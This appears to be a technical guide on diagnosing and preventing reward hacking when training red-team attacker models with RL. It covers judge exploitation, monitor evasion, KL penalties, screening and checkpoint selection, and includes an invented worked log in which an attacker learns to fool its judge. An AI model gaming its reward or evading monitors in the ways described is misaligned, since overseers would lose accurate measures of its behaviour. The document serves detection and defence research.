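*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looked for signs of this hidden stage in models learning to code. It tested whether a model could predict what a flawed checker would accept, as distinct from what was correct. This ability forecast when hacking would begin and how severe it would become, even while visible hacking was rare. Nobody seems to have tried this test on an attacker model.

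A sudden rise in reward can also have an innocent cause. The scoring may have changed, or the attacker may have made real progress, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker did when it began to earn its reasoning reward.

A jump can also come from the test system. If the scoring program counts an empty response or an unreadable verdict as a success, an outage looks like a sudden improvement in the attack. Liu and colleagues score both as failures, leave them out of the update and count them separately. That count is the first thing to check when a curve jumps. The next step is to rescore some stored rollouts from before the jump with the current judge. If their scores have gone up too, the judge has changed.

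### How quickly hacking appears

Two experiments with Qwen models on coding problems gave very different answers.

For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker scored the same code. The gap between the two scores directly measures unearned reward. In the published example run, the gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The models, mainly Qwen 3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions told them to look for exploits. Even this slow growth in the gap overstated the hacking, because many gaps came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker's weaker tests missed.

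A coding environment from December 2025 gave the opposite result. The prompt mentioned the name of the function that would test the code, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version of that function. Before training, Qwen3-4B did or attempted this in only 0.09% of its answers. In every run observed without countermeasures, it began hacking within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, about 79% of its answers on test problems were hacks.

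The number of loopholes probably explains part of the difference. The second environment had one loophole that worked on every problem, so each success with it made the model more likely to use it on other problems. EleutherAI's models faced many exploits, and one that worked on one problem often earned no reward on the next. Another EleutherAI experiment supports this explanation. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 exploits, a larger Qwen model used other exploits less than 5% of the time unless asked to, compared with about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen models may learn one exploit quickly but rarely go on to use different ones.

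How hard the problems are to solve honestly also matters. The single-loophole environment excluded problems that the model always solved, and the model initially solved only about 20% of the rest, so at first it seldom earned reward without hacking.

Training settings and chance also affect when hacking starts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 runs, most of them with that same loophole, and defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Making more attempts per problem could lead to earlier onset, as could putting easy problems first. Using five runs to estimate the median onset of five others with the same settings gave an average error of 24%.

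No experiment has varied these factors one at a time between the two environments, so their relative importance is unknown. Scoring an attacker with one general judge on every goal seems closer to the single-loophole case, while scoring it with separate programs for each goal seems closer to EleutherAI's.

In the runs where Wang and colleagues planted flaws, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began sooner when the shortcut already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training reinforced both together. For an attacker, a trick that often accompanies real successes would therefore be an early suspect.

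### Changes in length, entropy and KL divergence

Sudden changes in these columns are good reasons to read some attacks, but poor evidence of hacking. Longer outputs can mean that the judge is rewarding length or detail. Falling entropy can mean that the attacker is repeating one trick, and rising KL divergence can mean that it is writing text the reference model would rarely produce. But an attacker learning one long, effective attack would also produce all three changes.

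KL divergence is particularly hard to interpret. It grew throughout Gao and colleagues' runs, even early on, while the gold score was improving, so growth alone doesn't show that a policy is reward hacking. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, and it did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the settings.

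A serious hack can also leave the divergence almost unchanged, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out. Suppose an attacker learns to add one phrase that fools the judge, and the phrase goes from 1% of attacks to 90%. If nothing else changes, the divergence for a whole attack is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99}\approx 3.8$$

Averaged over 200 tokens, that is only 0.019 per token, which is easy to miss on a plot.

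Ordinary collapse can look like reward hacking in training logs. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small model that was supposed to write 20-character summaries but filled its 256-token limit with random numbers. Reward and its spread went flat, while KL divergence rose sharply and then fell to about 0.05 as the KL penalty pulled the model back. Despite the title, this was probably not reward hacking, because the reward function penalised every character beyond 20 and the long outputs scored badly. If reward rose along with length, a team can rule out this kind of collapse.

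Mahmoud and colleagues found a more informative number in the model's own probabilities. They put the judge's criteria in the prompt, sampled answers, and compared the answers' average log-probability per token without the criteria and with them:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, criteria})\big]$$

A value near zero means the model already answers much as it would if it could see the criteria. In all four main runs, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The measure may not work for attackers, because their judges' criteria usually describe the target's response and not the attacker's own text.

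### The gap between trained and new goals

A large difference between results on trained and new goals is another common reason for suspicion. The clearest numbers for attackers are those already mentioned from Padmakumar and colleagues' training on 15 goals:

| Attacker | Trained goals, scored by a model judge | New goals, scored by separate detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34% | 21% |
| Best after training | 85% | 29% |

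Training added 51 points in one column and about 8 in the other. An attacker that had learned to exploit model judges could produce this gap, but so could one that had improved without reward hacking, because the columns differ in both goals and scoring method.

The new goals may have been harder to score well on. The untrained attacker, which had no chance to learn reward hacking, also did worse on them. The mismatches between goals and detectors described earlier also lower both figures. For example, if they left both attackers at zero on two of the six new goals, the averages over the other four would be 31% before training and 44% after. The detectors can also inflate scores by counting a refusal in an unfamiliar form as a success.

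Overfitting to the trained goals is another possibility. Success on those goals was highest after three passes through the data, but on some new goals it peaked earlier.

The table lacks the two combinations needed to separate these explanations, which are trained goals scored by detectors and new goals scored by the model judge. If the gain on trained goals nearly disappeared under working detectors, the judge would be the most likely cause of the gap. If the gain remained, overfitting or harder goals would be more likely. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant hacking in the samples they read, which is better evidence than the gap about whether hacking occurred.

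### Checks that can confirm hacking

One way to confirm reward hacking is to score stored rollouts from several checkpoints, including the untrained attacker, with a judge that played no part in training. Using a judge from a different model family helps but isn't enough. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or covered the right subject without making the required point.

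A second judge can also miss problems if it is asked the same question as the training judge. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, panel judges with the list of criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the list, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. For attacker training, one additional judge could therefore use the original criteria, and another could be asked only what harm, if any, the target's response did.

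A team should test its second judge on both known successes and known failures, because high agreement with the training judge doesn't show that the second judge is right. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on their judge's verdicts, and it then agreed with 92.3% of them, presumably including some of the wrong ones. A different model correctly rejected 223 of the 274 false successes that a human reviewer had identified. But on a general set of rollouts, it confirmed only two thirds of the attacks that the training judge had counted as successful. Those rollouts had no human labels, so nobody knows how many of the unconfirmed attacks had really succeeded.

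**Random reading.** Pick rewarded rollouts at random from one checkpoint and have someone decide, without seeing the judge's reasons, whether the target did what the goal describes. If a share $q$ of the rewarded rollouts are false successes, the chance of finding none in 60 is $(1-q)^{60}$. This falls to 5% when

$$q=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 0.049$$

If 60 random readings contain no false successes, the share of false successes is probably below about 5%, with 95% confidence. If three are false, the best estimate is 5%, but the upper limit is about 12%.

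The rule holds only for a random sample and a reliable reader, so it doesn't apply to the 60 highest-scoring attacks or to 60 near-copies from one goal. If the reader misses half of the false successes, the limit doubles to about 10%. The limit also applies only to the checkpoint the sample came from, since hacking may start later.

Comparing early and late attacks side by side makes a trick easier to spot. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that does this using only the stored inputs, outputs and overall scores. It looks for a feature that has become more common, then narrows down when the change began. The best version placed the onset within 20 steps on average, while monitors that examined each output separately missed the hacking in three of six runs. Nearly identical responses with different scores are also worth looking for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes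 a coding model, treats them as a warning sign.

**Harmless control inputs.** When reading suggests a trick, the team can test it by keeping the suspicious feature of the attack, replacing the request with a harmless one, and having the judge score the target's response against the original goal. A sound judge should give the response no credit. If the judge often rewards these responses, the trick works on the judge. The team should also check that the trick became more common during training.

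**Held-out goals and targets.** A trick that produces false positives from the judge on every goal will also produce them on new goals, so good results from the same judge don't rule out hacking. Poor results on a new target may only reflect overfitting. Held-out tests are most useful when a second judge scores them too and the untrained attacker is run on the same tests.

### A worked example

The log below is invented. A team tests five checkpoints on the same 20 goals, with 20 attacks per goal, or 400 attacks per checkpoint. The reward is the training judge's yes-or-no verdict, and a second judge checks every attack the first marks as a success.

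| Step | Training judge's success rate | Share confirmed by second judge | Average length (tokens) | KL divergence | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 67% | 90 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 25% | 76% | 110 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 42% | 75% | 120 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 62% | 46% | 95 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 82% | 20% | 60 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

Reward rises steadily, and KL divergence and entropy look normal. The confirmed share is the first metric to look suspicious. By step 300, it has dropped from 75% to 46%, and attacks have started getting shorter.

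A strict second judge would not explain the drop, because the same judge confirmed three quarters of the successes at step 200. Chance is harder to rule out. If the second judge tends to confirm or reject all the attacks on a goal together, each share could have a standard error of about 10 points, and a drop of 29 points would be only about two standard errors of the difference. By step 400 the share has fallen by 55 points, or about four standard errors. The team also rescores the attacks from step 200 with the current training judge and gets the same results, so that judge hasn't changed.

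Next, someone reads 60 random successes from step 200 and 60 from step 400. They find that 13 are false at step 200 and 47 at step 400. In most of those 47, the attacker asked for a general overview of a subject, the target gave a harmless one, and the judge gave credit because the response mentioned the subject of the goal. The same person also checks 60 random failures from each checkpoint and finds no real successes.

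These readings are enough to estimate the quantities that the reward curve hides:

| | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate | 42% | 82% |
| False successes among those read | 22% | 78% |
| Estimated true success rate | 33% | 18% |
| Estimated share of failures that the judge rewards | 14% | 78% |

At step 400, for example, the true success rate is 82% times 13/60, or 18%. Another 64% of attacks are false successes, so 78% of the attacks that truly failed (64/82) were scored as successes. The true success rate has fallen by almost half while the reward has nearly doubled.

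The team then writes 40 clearly harmless overview requests on the same subjects, and the training judge marks 34 of the target's responses as successful attacks. Overview requests made up 2% of the attacks at step 0, 8% at step 200 and 74% at step 400, so the attacker learned to use the flaw during training. On 20 new goals, the step-400 attacker scores 79% with the training judge, but the second judge confirms only a fifth of those successes. Without the second judge, the team might have concluded from the 79% that the attacks generalise.

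The diagnosis is that reward hacking took over between steps 200 and 300. Scoring the checkpoints saved between those steps would narrow the range. Of the five checkpoints, step 200 is the best to keep, with a success rate of about 33%, not the 42% in the log.

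## Preventing instability and reward hacking

Restarting the invented run from step 200 would recover its best attacker, but with the same reward, the attacker would learn the same trick again. Preventing that means changing the reward, limiting how much updates change the attacker, or stopping training earlier. Each of these has a drawback, often that the attacker misses real attacks it would otherwise have found.

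### Multiplying scores instead of averaging them

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their main reward, $a(c+d)/200$, so that a response can't score well without matching the goal. The judge scores each response out of 10 for matching the goal ($a$), harm ($c$) and detail ($d$). A harmful, detailed response that has little to do with the goal might score 2, 10 and 10. Its reward would be $2\times 20/200=0.20$, whereas a plain average would give $22/30=0.73$.

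GRPO compares attacks within a group, so the order of their scores matters most. Suppose another attack in the group gets a partial answer to the right request, scored 8, 4 and 4. Its reward is 0.32 under the formula and 0.53 under the average. Multiplying ranks this attack above the one with the off-target response, but averaging ranks it below, so training on the average would push the attacker away from its goal.

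Their score for the attack prompt uses the same construction, multiplying faithfulness to the goal by the sum of the other two scores. A fluent prompt that no longer matches the goal therefore scores almost zero.

The drawback is a weaker signal early in training. When the target refuses, $c$ and $d$ are close to zero, so raising $a$ from 2 to 8 hardly changes the reward. Many groups then have nearly equal scores, and the attacker has to learn from the separate prompt score. The formula still adds harm and detail, so a harmless but detailed response could receive 0.5 in the earlier example. A full product, $acd/1000$, would give that response zero, but it would also halve the reward for a response scored 5, 5 and 5, from 0.25 to 0.125.

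Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test multiplied scores against averaged ones, so the case for multiplying rests on this arithmetic. That case also assumes that the judge scores $a$ correctly. If an attacker can fool the judge about whether a response matches the goal, multiplying offers no protection.

### Fixed rules for known tricks

Ordinary code can catch some reward hacks more reliably than a judge model. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues use rules to detect attackers that answer the request themselves and targets whose answers to English requests contain more than 30% non-Latin letters. Such rules take almost no compute.

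Rules against specific tricks cover only those that somebody has already noticed, and they can also block genuine attacks. If a rule bans numbered lists, the attacker will stop using them, and the team won't learn whether the target is vulnerable to attacks that contain them.

A rule's effect also depends on which part of the reward it sets to zero. The rule for attackers removes only the prompt score, which has a weight of 0.5, and leaves the attack reward, which has a weight of 1.0. An attacker that answers the request itself can therefore still collect whatever reward the judge gives the target's reply. If a trick makes the whole rollout worthless as evidence, removing the whole reward is safer.

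A milder option is to give different rewards to different kinds of failure. Padmakumar and colleagues gave −0.2 for a badly formatted output, 0 for a well-formatted attack that failed and 1.0 for one that succeeded. They also tried 0, 0.2 and 1.0 for the same three outcomes. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. The schemes therefore differ only in the reward gap between a success and a well-formatted failure, which is 1.0 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The first did better in validation when they trained on many goals, but they saw no substantial difference when training on one goal at a time.

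Both schemes reward correct formatting, and a reward of this kind led the attacker in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* to neglect attacking. The difference is probably due to how often attacks succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker succeeded 34% of the time before training, so if all goals were equally hard, only about $0.66^5$, or 13%, of its groups of five would contain no successful attack. Against a target that resists nearly every attack, the attacker would learn only formatting from almost every group. A team with such a target should reward only attacks that both succeed and have the right format.

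### Comparisons and harmless controls

In an experiment close to attacker training, Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately. One version based the score on how concerning the findings were, and another gave a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditors hacked both rewards by artificially producing alarming findings or by stating conclusions they had not established.

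Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, and this method was more robust. GRPO cancels any bias that raises every score in a group equally, so the improvement probably came from the judge seeing both investigations together. When two attacks both fail, one still wins the comparison, so a team using this method for attacks would need a separate check that the winner worked.

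The auditors raised too many false alarms unless the batches also included targets with nothing to find. In the best version, these targets made up half of each batch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reached an audit quality of 72.7 in that version, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%.

An attacker run could use a similar control by replacing the target, in some rollouts, with a script that always refuses or gives a harmless answer. Any reward earned in these rollouts is false by construction, so the program could turn it into a penalty. Groups with no false reward would have equal scores and leave the attacker unchanged. The control would use up part of the batch and miss tricks that depend on how the real target responds. It extends Rosu and Wang's result and still needs testing on attackers.

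### What the KL penalty costs, and what it protects

The KL penalty can keep attacks readable and slow harmful drift during training, but it also slows useful learning. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, larger penalties consistently gave lower rewards. Even a coefficient of 0.01 gave a clearly lower reward than training without a penalty, which came close to the maximum. Removing the penalty also saved memory and time because training no longer required running the reference model.

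The RedRFT benchmark seems to support the opposite conclusion. In it, Zheng and colleagues call both the KL penalty and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) essential. LoRA freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. They also found that large batches stabilise training. But their experiments used PPO, limited attacks to ten tokens and scored the target's replies with a hate-speech classifier. Wen and colleagues used GRPO, allowed much longer attacks and had a program check whether the agent took the right action. Both groups trained with LoRA, so they disagree only about the penalty.

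Teams that train attackers with GRPO have chosen very different settings:

| | KL coefficient | Learning rate | Attacks per goal or prompt | Source of the main reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0 | 0.00001 | 8 | Program |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 5 | Judge model, yes-or-no questions |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, single-turn | 0.1 | 0.000005 | 8 | Judge model, graded scores |

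All three produced effective attackers, so no particular coefficient is necessary. The table can't show which setting is best because the models, targets and judges also differ.

#### Is higher reward the right test?

Wen and colleagues judged the penalty by the reward the attacker reached. For their program, that is a reasonable measure of how much the penalty weakened the attacker, since a high reward mostly meant that the agent had actually carried out the injected instruction. It is little evidence of how well the penalty prevents reward hacking, because the program gave the attacker few chances to earn reward for false successes.

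Final reward is the wrong test when an attacker can fool the judge. A safeguard that prevents hacking should lower the training reward, because it removes the reward that the attacker gained by fooling the judge. In the invented log, choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would keep an attacker whose true success rate had fallen by almost half.

A fairer test would train attackers with and without the penalty, using several seeds for each, and score both on new goals with a judge that neither had trained against. It would compare each run's best checkpoint rather than its last, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

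Even then, the penalty will probably give only modest protection against hacking, because it discourages large changes in the text and a hack may need only a small one. In the earlier example, an attacker that learned to add one judge-fooling phrase moved only 0.019 per token from its starting behaviour. At a coefficient of 0.1, its penalty is 0.0019 per token. A wholly new style of attack that moved the attacker 0.5 per token would incur a penalty of 0.05, about 26 times as much.

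It is therefore better to treat the KL penalty as protection against unreadable text and runaway updates. Wen and colleagues' attacks stayed readable without the penalty once they had a format rule, presumably because the attacker started from a model that already wrote fluently. Bullwinkel and colleagues also limit sudden changes by raising the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training and scaling down any gradient whose norm exceeds 1.0. A gradient with a norm of 5 keeps its direction but shrinks to a fifth of its size, so one bad batch does less damage. Scaling does not correct a false reward that appears in every batch, because the updates still push the attacker in the same direction.

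#### A limit instead of a price

A fixed penalty has a price that somebody must choose in advance. Zheng and colleagues also support constrained training, in which the team sets a limit and the program adjusts the price:

$$\max\ J_E+\lambda_I J_I\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C\le\tau$$

Here $J_E$ is the average reward from the judge, $J_I$ is an average bonus for novelty with weight $\lambda_I$, $J_C$ is an average cost such as a gibberish score, and $\tau$ is the most cost that the team will accept. The usual way to enforce the limit is to subtract $\lambda_C(J_C-\tau)$ from the objective and update the price $\lambda_C$, called a Lagrange multiplier, as training proceeds:

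$$\lambda_C\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_C+\eta\,(J_C-\tau)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the limit is 5% gibberish, $\eta$ is 0.1 and a quarter of the attacks are gibberish. The price rises by 0.02 per update and reaches 1.0 after 50 updates. If gibberish then drops to 2%, the price falls by only 0.003 per update and takes more than 300 updates to return to zero. The attacker may spend that whole time under a penalty it no longer needs, so the log should include the price as well as the cost.

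In RedRFT, a constrained method, DiveR-CT, did better than CRT, which rewards novelty without such constraints. All the methods shared one PPO implementation, which makes the comparison fairer, though the two methods may differ in ways other than their constraints. A constraint also depends on an accurate measure, because if the gibberish detector passes nonsense, the attacker can write nonsense and stay within the limit.

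### Do varied goals prevent hacking or encourage it?

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that detailed prompts and varied judging criteria kept their attackers from reward hacking. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model, suggests that variety makes a different kind of hacking more likely. It proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about what will earn reward instead of about the task. In the toy model, enough diversity can make this reasoning dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first.

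A small calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a training run has 200 steps with one goal per step, and the odds that the attacker uses a strategy rise by 10% each time it trains on a goal where that strategy works. The attacker has a narrow trick that works on one goal and starts at odds of 1 to 100, and a general strategy that works on every goal but starts at 1 to a million.

| | Narrow trick | General strategy |
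|---|---|---|
| Growth with one goal | $1.1^{200}$, about 190 million-fold | about 190 million-fold |
| Growth with 15 goals | $1.1^{13.3}$, about 3.6-fold | about 190 million-fold |

When training uses one goal, the trick and the general strategy grow equally fast, so the trick, which starts out more common, stays more common. With 15 goals, the trick earns reward on only about 13 steps and remains rare, while the general strategy takes over. Training on varied goals therefore protects against tricks that work for only a few goals, but it favors tricks that work for all of them. Whether such a general trick appears depends on how common it was at the start and how long training lasts.

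The evidence that ordinary training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models from later in a reinforcement-learning run sided more with whatever they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this result in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is one replication on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, and it did not vary the diversity of the training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could settle the question better than arguments from toy models.

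An attacker's general strategy could be a phrase that makes one judge model approve almost anything, which requires no reasoning about reward. Padmakumar and colleagues varied the questions between goals, but the same model answered all of them within a run, so exploiting a flaw in that model could have earned reward on every goal. Success on new goals rose under separate detectors, which suggests that the attacker did not come to rely mainly on such a flaw.

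A team can keep the benefit of varied goals and reduce this risk by rotating judge models as well. The same judge must score all the attacks in a group. If a lenient judge gives 0.7 and a strict one gives 0.4 to equally good attacks in the same group, GRPO will treat the difference in strictness as a difference in quality. The team should also keep at least one judge out of training for the audits described earlier.

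### Penalising or discarding suspicious rollouts

A monitor is a second check that runs during training and flags rollouts that look like reward hacking. The program can then subtract a penalty from a flagged rollout's reward, or screen the rollout, which means discarding it so that it has no effect on the update.

The best evidence on the choice comes from models that were not attackers. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks with known loopholes, running every experiment with ten seeds. In the programming task, which was the one from December 2025, the model could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. In the other two, it could agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis or fill biographies with invented facts.

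#### When a penalty makes hacking unprofitable

Suppose that a real or false success earns 1, a penalty subtracts $k$, and the monitor gives the right answer with probability $q$, making its errors at random. A trick that always fools the judge earns $1-kq$ on average. An honest strategy with a true success rate of $s$ earns $s-k(1-q)$, because the monitor sometimes flags it by mistake. Honest attempts pay better when

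$$q>\frac{1+k-s}{2k}$$

| True success rate | Accuracy needed if $k=1$ | If $k=2$ | If $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 63% | 56% |
| 20% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| 2% | 99% | 75% | 62% |

Wong and colleagues give a similar calculation for their programming task. With a 90% accurate monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earned about 1.25, because the model could solve about 35% of the problems by then. An attacker facing a well-defended target is closer to the last row, so discouraging it from cheating would require a nearly perfect monitor or a heavy penalty.

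Under screening, a discarded rollout receives neither reward nor penalty, while every undetected trick still receives the full reward. If a monitor catches 90% of tricks, the remaining 10% still reinforce the behaviour. Screening therefore slows a trick's spread but never makes it less rewarding than an honest failure.

The December 2025 experiments, which used three seeds per setting, fit this account. Hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. When the monitor used the true labels, hacking ended near 0% with penalties and at 0.9% with screening. But at equal monitor accuracy, screening kept performance on the real task about 2.3 percentage points higher, presumably because mistakenly discarding an honest rollout does less harm than penalising it. In one screening run, the monitor was discarding more than half of the rollouts, so the few hacks it missed had a large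 influence on the remaining batch.

#### Why independent errors can matter more than accuracy

The calculation above assumes random errors, which an attacker can't exploit. Before training, a monitor that misses 5% of false successes, all of the same kind, looks better than one that misses a random 10%. But during training, the kind it misses is the only kind that still earns reward, so GRPO makes it more common. Once all the false successes are of that kind, this monitor catches none of them, while the one with random errors still catches 90%.

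Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These artificial monitors matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving performance. Models can learn to evade a monitor they are trained against, and the risk tends to grow as the monitor has more influence on the reward.

Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor way to choose a monitor. Four judge models performed similarly on such a test, but the more capable ones tended to hold up better in training. The model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with the strongest judge, compared with 12.7% after training with the judge used in most of the experiments. Letting judges reason before answering helped one and hurt another, so a team would have to test that choice for itself.

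For an attacker, one practical precaution is to recheck the monitor every few hundred steps on new rollouts labelled by a person. If its accuracy falls on recent attacks but not on old ones, the attacks have shifted toward kinds that the monitor misclassifies.

#### How strong the monitor should be

A monitor that rarely fires or carries a small penalty doesn't prevent hacking. Wong and colleagues measured the ratio of the average penalty's size to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps, and found that hacking was less common when this ratio was higher (correlation −0.65). But a penalty can also be too strong. When the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs degenerated and almost all of the model's answers were wrong.

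They recommend setting the monitor to catch most hacks, even if this causes more false alarms. They also recommend discarding flagged rollouts instead of penalising them when the monitor is a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity), but discarding brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge model.

Their tests of these recommendations gave uneven results. On the medical task, the improved monitors reduced hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On biographies, an improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points but an improved probe reduced it by only 9, and screening seemed to make the probe slightly less effective.

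Easier problems also helped. On the hardest set, where the model initially solved 20% of the problems, all ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking. On a set where it initially solved 49%, six of ten did. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so it is suggestive at best. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easier set, which is firmer evidence. The result makes sense because legitimate solutions earn reward more often when the problems are easier. For attackers, this is another reason, besides the training signal, to include an easier target or easier goals early in training.

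Ten seeds are far better than one, but they can still miss a failure. If a safeguard fails in a quarter of runs, there is about a 6% chance that none of ten runs will show it. These experiments also used one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew, which let them label every hack. An attacker's false successes are harder to define, and a monitor for them would mostly be a second judge. Once that judge's verdicts affect training, they no longer provide an independent test, so the team needs a separate test for the finished attacker.

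#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep unwanted behaviour from carrying over after training. The training prompt explicitly requests or permits the behaviour, so that the model learns to do it only when asked, and the team then removes that instruction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares this method with the use of penalties, testing both on a programming task and a medical task. Models trained with the best interventions performed about as well as models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking, but results varied between runs.

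In the December 2025 experiments, inoculation prompting only partly prevented reward hacking. Some runs rarely hacked at test time, while others learned the behaviour almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced performance the most.

Inoculation suits attacker training poorly because the attacks written during training are part of what a red team wants, and inoculation doesn't remove the false successes among them. A team that plans to use only the finished attacker has more to gain, but much of the training would still have rewarded the wrong thing.

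### When to stop, and which checkpoint to keep

Stopping training early prevents any fault that would appear later and needs no extra computation, but choosing when to stop is hard. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their co-trained target from the point where the attack reward levelled off, because neither model improved after that.

That rule is riskier for choosing an attacker. In the invented log, the plateau came only after the hack had taken over. The rule is safe only if reward and true success level off together, which a team has to check with a judge not used in training.

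Choosing a checkpoint by its success on familiar goals can also mean training for too long. Padmakumar and colleagues used a validation set with the same goals as the training data. The checkpoint after three passes did best on it, even though success on some new goals had peaked earlier. They suspect overfitting after the first pass, but the evidence comes from one run per setting. Each pass took about 15 hours on two machines with eight GPUs each, so stopping after the first would have saved about 30 hours and might have produced a better attacker for those new goals.

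Validation goals should differ from training goals, and the final result should come from a third set. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest of several noisy validation scores tends to overestimate its success rate. With 100 independent attacks and a true success rate of 85%, each score has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the highest of their scores will be about 5 points too high on average.

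Regular testing adds fairly little compute. Testing 400 attacks takes about as many rollouts as six training steps of 64, so testing every 50 steps adds roughly 12% more rollouts, plus the calls to the second judge. A sensible rule is to stop training when confirmed success on the validation goals has not improved for several tests in a row, and to keep the checkpoint from before the decline. If variety matters, the team should measure it in the same tests, because the most successful checkpoint may also be among the most repetitive.

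### What to check when a run is in trouble

The list below starts with checks that take little time or compute. It covers the judge before the optimiser because a lower learning rate can't correct a false reward.

1. Pause the run, save the current checkpoint and read about twenty recent rollouts, including the target's responses. Gibberish, endless text and constant repetition are usually obvious.
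2. Look for failed calls and unreadable verdicts, then rescore some old rollouts with the current judge. If their scores have changed, rescore the rest before drawing conclusions from the curve.
3. Compare the swings in reward with the expected noise. If they are similar and the attacks look normal, resume the run unchanged.
4. Count the uniform groups, with all-failure and all-success groups kept separate, and plot each reward component. If nearly all groups fail, add an easier target or easier goals. If nearly all succeed, test the judge before choosing a harder target.
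5. Have a judge from outside training score the successes from several checkpoints, and have a person read a random sample. If false successes have become more common, return to a checkpoint from before the increase and fix the flaw in the reward. A penalty or a monitor can supplement that repair.
6. If the successes are real but have become rarer, run an older checkpoint against the same target to find out whether the attacker or the target has changed. If the attacker has got worse, check output length, any entropy bonus and the gap between the generating and training programs, and only then reduce the learning rate.
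7. Restart from the last good checkpoint with one change, and run an unchanged copy for comparison. Use several seeds for both. If the original fault occurs in half of all runs, three restarts will all escape it by luck one time in eight.
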